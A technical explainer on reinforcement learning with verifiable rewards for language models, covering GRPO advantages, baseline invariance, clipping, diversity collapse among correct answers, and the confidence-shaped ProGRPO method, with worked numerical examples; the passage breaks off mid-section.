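# Advantage shaping for diverse correct answers, and the risk of rewarding incorrect ones

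## What is an advantage, and how does training on checked answers use it?

Language models acquire much of their skill in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This training gives each response an *advantage*, a number that determines how strongly training reinforces or suppresses that response. It also tends to cause diversity collapse, in which a model keeps repeating the few correct solutions it was already likely to produce. One remedy, *advantage shaping*, adds a bonus to the advantage of unusual or uncertain responses. Wrong answers are often unusual and uncertain too, so the bonus can end up favouring them.

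### From a checked answer to an update

The *policy* is the model under training, viewed as a probability distribution. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. A *response* is one complete sampled answer, including its reasoning (papers also call it a rollout, trajectory or path). The model generates it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

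A *verifier* then marks the response correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-AI used simple verifiers in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For maths problems, a rule compared the model's final answer with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Neither method checked the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI didn't use neural reward models (networks trained to grade responses) for these tasks, because a policy can learn to exploit them in a large training run. Training with these marks and a reward for following the required format raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

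Write $r(y)=1$ for a correct response and $r(y)=0$ for an incorrect one. Training tries to raise the expected reward, but nobody can sum over all possible responses to find out which way to move the parameters. The way round this is the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which turns the gradient into an average over samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the derivation in full; its result is

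$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

In words: sample some responses, work out for each one the direction in parameter space that would make it more likely, and step in that direction in proportion to its reward. Practical methods replace the raw reward with a signed weight $A$, the *advantage*, so that each sampled response contributes

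$$A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

to the update. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The textbook meaning of the word is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same starting point. When the verifier marks only the final answer, every token of the response carries the same advantage, so a correct response with a muddled middle paragraph gets its muddle reinforced along with everything else.

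### GRPO and its two numbers

To say "better than average" one needs the average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, normally gets it from a second network that learns to predict it. For a language model that second network is about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO): sample a *group* of $G$ responses to the same prompt and use their mean reward. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. With $\bar r$ for the mean reward and $s_r$ for the standard deviation, the advantage of response $i$ is

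$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}.$$

With marks of 0 and 1, only the number $K$ of correct responses matters. The mean is $K/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{G}\left(1-\tfrac{K}{G}\right)}$. Substituting $r=1$ and then $r=0$ gives

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-K}{K}}, \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = -\sqrt{\frac{K}{G-K}}.$$

For a group of eight:

| Correct responses $K$ (of 8) | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each incorrect response | Total weight on either side |
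|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

The positive and negative weights always sum to zero, so when one response out of eight is correct, the seven incorrect ones split a penalty equal in size to the correct one's reward. Each incorrect response is therefore penalized least on hard prompts, where correct answers are rare. Adding a bonus of 0.4 turns a weight of −0.38 into a positive 0.02, but only raises a weight of −2.65 to −2.25.

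The exact figures depend on the implementation. Some code computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which gives +2.475 and −0.354 in the first row, the values in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026). A variant named Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages nearly three times smaller for groups of eight, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This matters for shaping because a bonus of a given size is then nearly three times as large relative to the advantages.

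If all eight responses are correct, or all eight incorrect, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The derivation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the length of a prompt's update scales with the standard deviation of its rewards, which peaks when the group splits evenly. Groups with identical rewards become more common during training because the policy gets all eight responses right on more prompts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) aims to address this problem, while DAPO, another GRPO variant, filters these groups out.

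Unanimous groups are no longer harmless once the advantage includes a bonus. In an all-incorrect group, the bonus would be the only signal, and it would reinforce some incorrect responses over others. *Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) adds a confidence term to the GRPO advantage and switches it off for such groups.

### Adding the same number to every response

Suppose a trainer adds a constant $c$ to the advantage of every response to a prompt. On average, nothing happens. The extra contribution is $c$ times the expected gradient of the log-probability, and that expectation is zero:

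$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting the same constant from the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the expected update, because the probabilities of the responses must sum to one. The constant may differ between prompts, but it must not depend on which response the policy sampled. This constant is called a *baseline*, and it is usually subtracted to make the update less noisy.

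Because of baseline invariance, the sign of a single advantage matters less than it seems to. Giving correct responses +1 and incorrect ones 0 produces the same average update as giving them +0.5 and −0.5, even though the first scheme never gives an incorrect response a negative weight, because incorrect responses lose probability whenever correct ones gain it. Only differences between responses' advantages affect the average update, so adding a bonus of 0.3 to every response leaves it unchanged, while adding the bonus to just one incorrect response changes it. In plain GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so an advantage is negative exactly when it is below average. This may no longer be true after shaping.

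That argument assumes exact averages over fresh samples, which real training doesn't have. A group of eight is a small sample from an enormous space of responses. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this can matter in bandits, toy problems in which a learner chooses repeatedly among a few actions with fixed payoffs. It compared baselines that made the updates equally noisy. With a low baseline, most sampled actions got a positive weight, so the policy reinforced whatever it happened to draw and became more likely to draw it again, which the paper called committal behaviour. With a high baseline, the policy kept trying other actions for longer. In a two-action problem with payoffs of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the step size. These experiments used natural policy gradient,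 which magnifies the update for rarely chosen actions, so the percentages should not carry over to language models, though the mechanism plausibly does. Adding a positive bonus to every advantage amounts to lowering the baseline, so it would favour commitment to the responses already sampled.

Small groups also distort the advantages, because the group mean includes the response's own reward and groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect drop out. If a policy answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time and advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the ideal advantages are +0.90 for a correct response and −0.10 for an incorrect one. With groups of eight, the formulas in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) give averages of about +0.79 and −0.17 in the groups that remain.

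Reuse of samples causes further trouble. Generating responses is slow, so trainers usually take several update steps on one batch. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, which means that by the last mini-batch the policy had already moved 15 times since it wrote them. The standard correction multiplies each term by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}},$$

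the probability under the current policy divided by the probability under the policy that did the sampling. With the full ratio in place a constant still cancels on average. Without it, the constant adds $c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for every old response, which for positive $c$ is the gradient of ordinary supervised imitation. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets a shifted baseline in this setting as just such a pull back towards the sampling policy.

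PPO and GRPO use the ratio but *clip* it. For each token they maximise

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ often set to 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the incentive to raise the token's probability disappears once the token is 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it disappears once the token is 20% less likely. Movement in the wrong direction stays fully exposed: when a token in an incorrect response has become *more* likely, the penalty still applies. At the first step after sampling, $\rho = 1$ and clipping does nothing. Later it matters a good deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint. Settings vary widely, though: DeepSeek-AI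 used $\epsilon = 10$ in one stage of training DeepSeek-R1, which leaves almost everything unclipped.

Clipping breaks baseline invariance because the sign of the advantage decides which limit applies. If a change of baseline raises an advantage from −0.38 to +0.02, clipping limits how far the token's probability can rise instead of how far it can fall, and the terms that cancel without clipping no longer cancel. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) truncates the ratio slightly differently and also attributes the baseline's effect to clipping alone.

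### Confidence, token entropy and Pass@k

*Confidence* is a score computed from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own response. A natural choice is the geometric mean of those probabilities, but most tokens in a chain of reasoning are nearly certain and drown out the rest. Li and colleagues therefore average over only the least certain fifth or so of the tokens, a set $T$:

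$$c(y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

If a ten-token response has eight tokens with probability 0.98, one with 0.5 and one with 0.2, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.78 over all ten tokens and 0.32 over the two least likely.

Related papers define confidence differently. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) defines it as the log of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability under a reference model, the starting point of training, so it measures how much training has raised the response's probability. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, measure how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, which is much closer to entropy.

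*Token entropy* describes how spread out the next-token distribution is at one position. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use the standard definition. If $p_v$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

If there are only two possible tokens, each with probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (in natural logarithms). It falls to 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Entropy does not depend on which token the model drew, whereas the confidence score uses the drawn token's probability, which in the second case is either 0.9 or 0.1.

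*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is plain accuracy. (The small $k$ counts attempts at test time and has nothing to do with $K$, the number of correct responses in a training group.) Drawing exactly $k$ responses and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so Cheng and colleagues and many others use an unbiased estimator due to Chen and colleagues (2021). Draw $n \geq k$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of size $k$ contains at least one of them:

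$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With $n=8$, $c=2$ and $k=4$ there are 70 subsets, of which 15 contain no correct response, so the estimate is $1 - 15/70 = 0.79$. The shortcut $1-(1-2/8)^4$ gives 0.68, and such shortcuts underestimate Pass@k on average. Pass@1 and Pass@k can move in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with plain GRPO, average Pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 37.6%, while Pass@32 fell from 57.1% to 54.7%.

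### An entropy bonus in the loss and a term in the advantage

Descriptions like "adding entropy" can refer to two quite different techniques. The older one adds the term $\beta \sum_t H_t$, with a small coefficient $\beta$, to the training objective; PPO already had this as an option in 2017. Because the entropy depends on the parameters, the term has its own gradient, $\beta \sum_t \nabla_\theta H_t$, which pushes the policy towards flatter distributions regardless of the verifier's result.

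Programmers *detach* a term added to the advantage, meaning that the software treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. The term therefore only rescales each sampled token's contribution to the gradient. Cheng and colleagues add entropy this way.

The two-token example shows the difference between adding entropy to the loss and adding it to the advantage. Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, the raw score of the common token minus that of the rare one, and the tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of the entropy with respect to $\theta$ is −0.20, so an entropy bonus in the loss moves the probabilities closer together, whichever token the policy drew. If the detached entropy, 0.33, is added to the advantage instead, the effect depends on the token. Drawing the common token adds a push on $\theta$ of $0.33 \times 0.1 = +0.03$, which makes the distribution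 sharper. Drawing the rare token adds a push of $0.33 \times (-0.9) = -0.29$. Because the policy draws the common token nine times as often, the average push is exactly zero.

Baseline invariance also applies at the level of one token. The entropy at a position depends on the text so far and not on the token drawn next, so a detached entropy term is itself a baseline. Any effect it has must come from finite samples, clipping, or an extra rule that ties it to the verifier's mark, such as Cheng and colleagues' cap on the term at a fraction of the advantage's size. A detached confidence term does not cancel when subtracted from the advantage, because confidence depends on the tokens actually drawn. Even with perfect averages, subtracting it shifts probability from responses that are likely under the model to unlikely ones, whether or not they are correct.

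## Why does this training concentrate on a few correct answers?

GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage, so it's not obvious why some correct responses should become more likely relative to others. Suppose a policy has only three possible responses to a geometry problem: a correct solution using coordinates (probability 0.30), a correct solution using similar triangles (0.10), and a wrong answer (0.60). The coordinate solution starts out three times as likely as the triangle solution, and diversity collapse would increase that ratio. A decrease in the wrong answer's probability is just learning rather than collapse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) includes this distinction in its definition of collapse.

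### One step under two update rules

The toy policy keeps one score, or *logit*, $z_i$ for each response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Write $V$ for the pass rate, the total probability of a correct response, here 0.4. Subtracting this mean from the rewards leaves +0.6 for both correct solutions and −0.4 for the wrong answer. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes each logit by

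$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i - V).$$

With $\eta = 1$, the logits move by 0.18, 0.06 and −0.24. The two correct solutions have the same advantage, but the coordinate solution's logit moves three times as far because the gradient contains the factor $\pi_i$.

A *natural-gradient* step measures its length by how much the probabilities change, where a plain step measures it by how much the parameters change. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, write both rules as logit updates, and for a softmax policy the only difference is that the natural gradient lacks the factor $\pi_i$:

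$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(r_i - V).$$

Both correct logits now rise by 0.6, so their ratio stays where it was.

| | Coordinates | Triangles | Wrong | Ratio of the correct pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 3.0 |
| One natural-gradient step | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.356 | 3.0 |
| One plain step | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 | 3.38 |
| Many tiny plain steps, to 90% correct | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |
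| Many tiny plain steps, to 99% correct | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 24 |

The bottom rows come from following the exact gradient in very small steps. The triangle solution's probability rises at first, peaks at about 0.125, and then falls below where it was before training. Its advantage is positive throughout, but its probability falls because the coordinate solution grows faster and the probabilities have to sum to one.

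Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the general rule for two equally rewarded responses to one prompt. Up to a constant, the plain gradient changes the logarithm of their ratio at the rate

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V).$$

In the example, this is $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, so the ratio rises to $3 \times e^{0.12} = 3.38$. A lead therefore reinforces itself until the policy stops making mistakes. GRPO's division by the standard deviation roughly doubles the first step, which raises the ratio to 3.83 instead of 3.38. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds the same dependence on current probability for single tokens.

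Nothing in the reward restores the ratio. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that any policy with all its probability on correct responses is a stationary point of the RLVR objective. A policy that always writes the coordinate solution scores 1, and so does one that splits evenly between coordinates and triangles, so the details of the update determine which policy training reaches.

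So equal advantages don't force collapse by themselves. A natural-gradient learner with exact averages would reach a perfect score while keeping the original 3-to-1 odds. Real training is closer to the plain rule, but not identical. Most trainers use the optimiser Adam or a variant, which rescales the step for each parameter separately. A language model also has no separate logit for each response. It uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that favours coordinates on one problem can also favour them on others, which the toy model leaves out.

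### What a small group of samples misses

The table assumes exact averages over all possible responses, but training samples perhaps eight. Using so few samples is a second cause of concentration, even when the update rule preserves ratios.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse it in a simplified setting. Draw $N$ responses from the base model, the model as it stands before this training. Give reward 1 to each correct response that turned up, and 0 to everything else, including correct responses that did not turn up. Then find the policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times its *KL divergence* from the base model, a measure of how far the two distributions differ. The solution has a closed form:

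$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward as the samples revealed it and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

They draw two propositions from this. The first, *selection bias*, is that a correct response is more likely to gain probability if the base model already favoured it. The trainer can only reward a response it samples, and the chance of sampling it at least once in $N$ samples is $1-(1-\pi_{\text{base}})^N$. With eight samples, this chance is 94% for the coordinate solution and 57% for the triangle solution.

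*Reinforcement bias* means that when the samples include every correct response, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had. This widens the absolute gap between correct responses but doesn't change their ratio, so the arithmetic doesn't support Gai and colleagues' claim that reinforcement bias is a further cause of sharpening. For example, with $\beta = 1$ and both solutions sampled, the coordinate solution gains 0.183 and the triangle solution gains 0.061. The coordinate solution was already three times as likely, so both grow by 61% and the ratio stays at 3.0. The resulting probabilities are the same as after the natural-gradient step above.

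In this model, then, selection does all the concentrating. The example has only four cases:

| Correct solutions among eight samples | Chance | Ratio after training, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 53% | 3.0 |
| Coordinates only | 41% | 8.2 |
| Triangles only | 4% | 1.1 |
| Neither | 2% | 3.0 |

Training widens the gap ten times as often as it narrows it. Drawing more samples helps, but less so for very rare solutions. A set of 64 samples would almost always include the triangle solution, but would still miss a solution with probability 0.001 about 94% of the time.

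Gai and colleagues say that training penalises likely errors more heavily and so flattens the distribution over errors. This is true of the plain gradient but not of their closed-form solution, which multiplies the probability of every wrong answer by the same factor, $1/Z$. Their remedy, which changes the reward differently for correct and incorrect responses, doesn't depend on that claim.

Lochab and colleagues study the plain update with sampling, using a softmax policy with three correct outputs whose probabilities they could track exactly. When one correct output started ahead, its lead grew until it held nearly all the probability. The policy also collapsed onto one correct output when it started out uniform. The first few groups contained slightly more of one correct output by chance, the update made that output more likely, and later groups then contained more of it. With exact gradients,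 the correct outputs would have stayed equally likely from a uniform start, since $\pi_1 - \pi_2 = 0$, so the initial imbalance came from sampling noise, which the update then amplified.

A correct solution is unlikely to recover once its probability falls well below one over the group size, because most groups then contain no example of it. For instance, a solution with probability 0.001 appears in about 0.8% of groups of eight. In the other groups it gets no direct reinforcement, and it tends to lose probability as other correct responses gain.

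### Frequent responses and growing tokens

*ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) traces concentration to two parts of the GRPO update and changes both. The first is the sum over sampled responses. A likely response appears more often in the group, so it contributes more to the total gradient. This is the factor $\pi_i$ from the toy model, described as a count. The second is the ratio $\rho = p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$, which multiplies each token's gradient, so a token that has become more likely since sampling gets a larger update.

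Their response-level correction divides each response's contribution by its expected count in the group, $G\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$. This is unusable as written because the probability of a long response is extremely small. They use the geometric mean of its token probabilities instead, which makes the correction much weaker than the one their argument calls for. For example, if two 500-token responses have mean token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, the policy is about 76,000 times as likely to produce the first, but their weights differ by only 2%. The weight therefore slightly favors responses with less probable tokens. Because it is always positive and multiplies the advantage, it can't change the advantage's sign, unlike the added bonuses discussed in later sections.

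For tokens, ReCo replaces $\rho$ with

$$\frac{p_\theta(1-p_\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}.$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as the choice becomes certain. If training moves a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the ordinary ratio is 1.06 and the new one is 0.53, so the push towards certainty halves. If the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.12, the ordinary ratio is 1.20 and the new one is 1.17, so the push barely changes.

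It is less clear how much the ordinary ratio contributes to collapse, because Park and colleagues' analysis omits clipping, which limits the ratio's effect.

The method does work, at least for Pass@k at large $k$. Park and colleagues trained three models on the MATH dataset of competition problems with eight responses per prompt, and averaged Pass@64 over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Base | GRPO | ReCo |
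|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5% | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7% | 46.2% | 57.5% |

At small $k$, ReCo and GRPO performed about equally. On the 1.5B model, the response weight alone reached 68.1% and the token ratio alone 67.7%, so either change captures most of the gain. ReCo also kept responses more varied. When 16 responses per prompt were sampled during training of the 7B model, nearly all differed in their first 300 characters at the start. By step 580, the share of distinct openings had dropped to 66% under GRPO but only to 95% under ReCo.

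These results show that weakening the update on confident responses and near-certain tokens preserves coverage. They are weaker evidence for the counting argument, because the weight ReCo actually uses is only weakly related to how often a response occurs.

### Positive advantages and the loss of entropy

Another way to find the cause is to switch off half of the update. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In one run they used only tokens with positive or zero advantages, which come from correct responses. In another they used only tokens with negative or zero advantages, from incorrect ones. The model's token entropy before training was about 0.37. The accuracy figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

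| Training | Token entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

Training that only reinforced correct responses reduced entropy to nearly zero and left Pass@64 slightly below the base model's. Training that only penalised incorrect responses raised entropy well above its starting value and doubled Pass@1.

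According to Jin and colleagues, training concentrates on a few correct answers because the policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely. Positive advantages therefore sharpen the distribution, and negative ones flatten it.

That explanation must be incomplete, because baseline invariance means that with exact averages both runs would push the policy in the same direction on any one prompt. The runs do weight prompts differently, since keeping only the positive side puts relatively more weight on hard prompts. But a sixtyfold difference in entropy is most likely due in large part to effects that exact averages leave out.

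Small samples may be one cause. In the earlier example of a common token with probability 0.9 and a rare one with 0.1, giving every draw the same positive advantage has no effect on average. But 43% of sets of eight draws don't include the rare token at all. In those sets, positive advantages can only sharpen the distribution and negative advantages can only flatten it. The sharpening is the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues saw in bandits with a low baseline.

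Clipping concentrates probability further. With the usual limit of 20%, a rare token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.10 gets no further encouragement once it reaches 0.12. For a common token at 0.90, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restricts the updates that would spread probability out but not the ones that concentrate it. Consistent with this, when Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy was 0.54, compared with 0.018 at the default setting. Removing clipping altogether gave 0.067. With a single update per batch, where clipping has no effect, entropy was 0.118, still far below 0.37, so clipping accounts for only part of the loss.

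Negative advantages can also reduce variety. Yu and colleagues point out that penalising an already unlikely token sharpens the distribution, since the probability it loses goes mostly to likelier tokens.

Jin and colleagues propose *Positive-Advantage Reweighting* as a remedy. It multiplies every positive advantage by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and leaves the penalties on incorrect responses at full strength. They tried three schedules for $\lambda$. The first holds it at 0 for the first half of training and then raises it steadily to 1. The second raises it epoch by epoch. The third, the entropy-guided version in the table, starts it at 0 and then, at every step, raises it by 0.05 if entropy is above a target of 0.2 and lowers it by 0.05 if entropy is below.

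The gains over GRPO are modest, at 0.7 points of Pass@1 and 1.9 points of Pass@64. A rival method, Clip-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy, reached a higher Pass@64 of 75.8% with the same Pass@1 as GRPO. Outside mathematics, the reweighted model did worse. Its average Pass@64 on a programming benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark was 50.0%, compared with 52.5% for GRPO and 55.3% for the base model.

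The method also treats all correct responses alike. In the toy model, it would shrink the advantages of the coordinate and triangle solutions by the same factor, so the ratio between the two solutions would still grow, but more slowly. Reversing that growth requires a term that differs between the two solutions, such as the confidence term in *Back to Basics*.

### Do trained models still fall behind their base models?

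Much of the concern about collapse goes back to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* As Yu and colleagues summarise it, RLVR mostly made models quicker to find solutions the base model could already reach, and could reduce how many problems they solved given many attempts.

As of late 2026, that shortfall seems to depend on the model, benchmark and training recipe rather than being a general law. At 64 attempts in Park and colleagues' GRPO runs, the trained Llama model scored below its base model on all five benchmarks, falling from 21.5% to 6.7% on AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on both AIME sets and lost a little on the other three benchmarks. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised success at small $k$ and left it flat at large $k$. Park and colleagues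 and Jin and colleagues trained only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

A fall in Pass@k is only indirectly linked to collapse among correct answers. In the toy model, Pass@8 starts at 98% and only rises as the coordinate solution takes over, because one reliable solution is enough for a high Pass@k. Concentrating on one correct solution to a problem the model can already solve therefore doesn't lower Pass@k on that problem. Any drop would have to come from other problems, where coordinates fail and similar triangles would have worked.

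To look for this connection, Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six RLVR methods, one run each, and sorted the valid correct solutions by strategy. Every trained model for which they could report a result used a narrower range of strategies than its base model. The models that kept more strategies also tended to have higher Pass@k at large $k$, though Yu and colleagues call that association exploratory.

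## How does a confidence term hold back responses the model already favours?

In plain GRPO, the coordinate solution becomes increasingly more likely than the triangle solution, even though both get the same advantage. Adding a term to the advantage that is smaller for the solution the policy already favours can counter this. In February 2026, Li and colleagues based such a term on confidence and named the method ProGRPO. It changes only one line of GRPO, so it is the clearest case to study.

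### The shaped advantage

ProGRPO replaces the GRPO advantage $A_i$ of response $y_i$ to prompt $x$ with

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \alpha\,\big(c(x) - c(y_i)\big).$$

Here $c(y_i)$ is the confidence of the response, and $c(x)$ is the same score computed over the prompt tokens. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term and is 0.3 in the main experiments. A response's shaped advantage decreases as its confidence increases.

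Both scores use the geometric mean over the least likely fifth of the tokens, as defined in the first section. Li and colleagues chose that fraction because earlier work found that about 20% of positions steer a chain of reasoning. Suppose the tokens in two responses all have probability 0.98, except for the least likely fifth, which have probability 0.5 in one response and 0.3 in the other. The geometric means over all tokens are 0.86 and 0.77. Over the least likely fifth they are 0.50 and 0.30, so the term acts on a gap more than twice as wide.

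The selection is slightly imprecise because the earlier finding concerned positions where the next-token distribution is spread out, while ProGRPO selects improbable tokens. It therefore also includes the occasional improbable token sampled at a position where the model gave nearly all the probability to another token.

One training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the verifier marks them.
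2. The trainer computes the ordinary GRPO advantages.
3. If all eight marks agree, the advantages stay as they are, at zero.
4. Otherwise the trainer finds the least likely fifth of the prompt's tokens and computes $c(x)$, then does the same for each response to get $c(y_i)$.
5. It adds $0.3\,(c(x) - c(y_i))$ to every advantage in the group, whatever the verifier's mark.
6. The clipped GRPO loss uses $\tilde A_i$ for every token of response $i$, with the probability ratio limited to between 0.8 and 1.28.

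The trainer already computes token probabilities for the ratio $\rho$, so the term adds little computation. The loss has no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

When a response is over-confident, its stock phrases, such as "the answer is", get less reinforcement along with its reasoning, because step 6 gives every token in the response the same shaped advantage. Li and colleagues argue that the method leaves these phrases alone because their tokens are nearly certain and so never enter the confidence score, but the update still applies to those tokens.

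### Two reference points

The formula and the algorithm compare a response's confidence with that of the prompt, but the proofs in the appendix compare it with $\bar c$, the mean confidence of the responses in the group. Li and colleagues explain there that the reference has to vary between prompts because confidence is high on easy prompts and low on hard ones. A fixed threshold would therefore penalise every correct response to an easy prompt. Subtracting the group mean removes whatever the responses to a prompt have in common.

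Prompt confidence measures how predictable the wording of a question is, so it can be high even when the question is very hard to answer. However, whichever reference is used, its value is the same for all eight responses, so by baseline invariance the choice makes almost no difference to the exact average update. The choice can still matter because of small samples and clipping.

A language model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to somebody else's, so $c(x)$ is probably below most of the $c(y_i)$. The term would then lower nearly every advantage in the group, which amounts to raising the baseline. In the bandit experiments by Chung and colleagues, the policy kept trying other actions for longer when the baseline was high. Part of ProGRPO's effect may therefore come from this general shift rather than from the comparison between responses.

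### A worked group of eight

Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so plain GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of 1.00. Suppose also that their confidences are 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, the mean confidence of all eight is 0.55, and the prompt's confidence is 0.25.

| Confidence of the correct response | GRPO | Shaped, group mean as reference | Shaped, prompt as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
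| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.94 |

The most confident response gets about 9% less reinforcement than the least confident one. Changing the reference lowers all four numbers by 0.09, so the differences between them stay the same.

The confidence term acts as negative feedback. If training raises the confidence of the last response from 0.45 to 0.75, its advantage falls from 1.03 to 0.94, so the next update reinforces it less. With $\alpha = 0.3$, ProGRPO still reinforces every correct response in a mixed group of eight. The smallest advantage such a response can have before the term is applied is 0.38, and the term can change it by at most 0.3 because confidence lies between 0 and 1. The term can also lighten the penalties on the four incorrect responses, and Li and colleagues' proof that these stay suppressed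 holds only for a small enough $\alpha$.

### Is the feedback strong enough to stop a growing lead?

In the geometry problem from the previous section, the policy produces the coordinate solution with probability 0.30, the triangle solution with 0.10 and the wrong answer with 0.60. If their confidences are 0.75, 0.45 and 0.55, the probability-weighted average confidence is 0.60. GRPO gives both correct solutions an advantage of 1.22, while shaping lowers the coordinate solution's advantage to 1.18 and raises the triangle solution's to 1.27.

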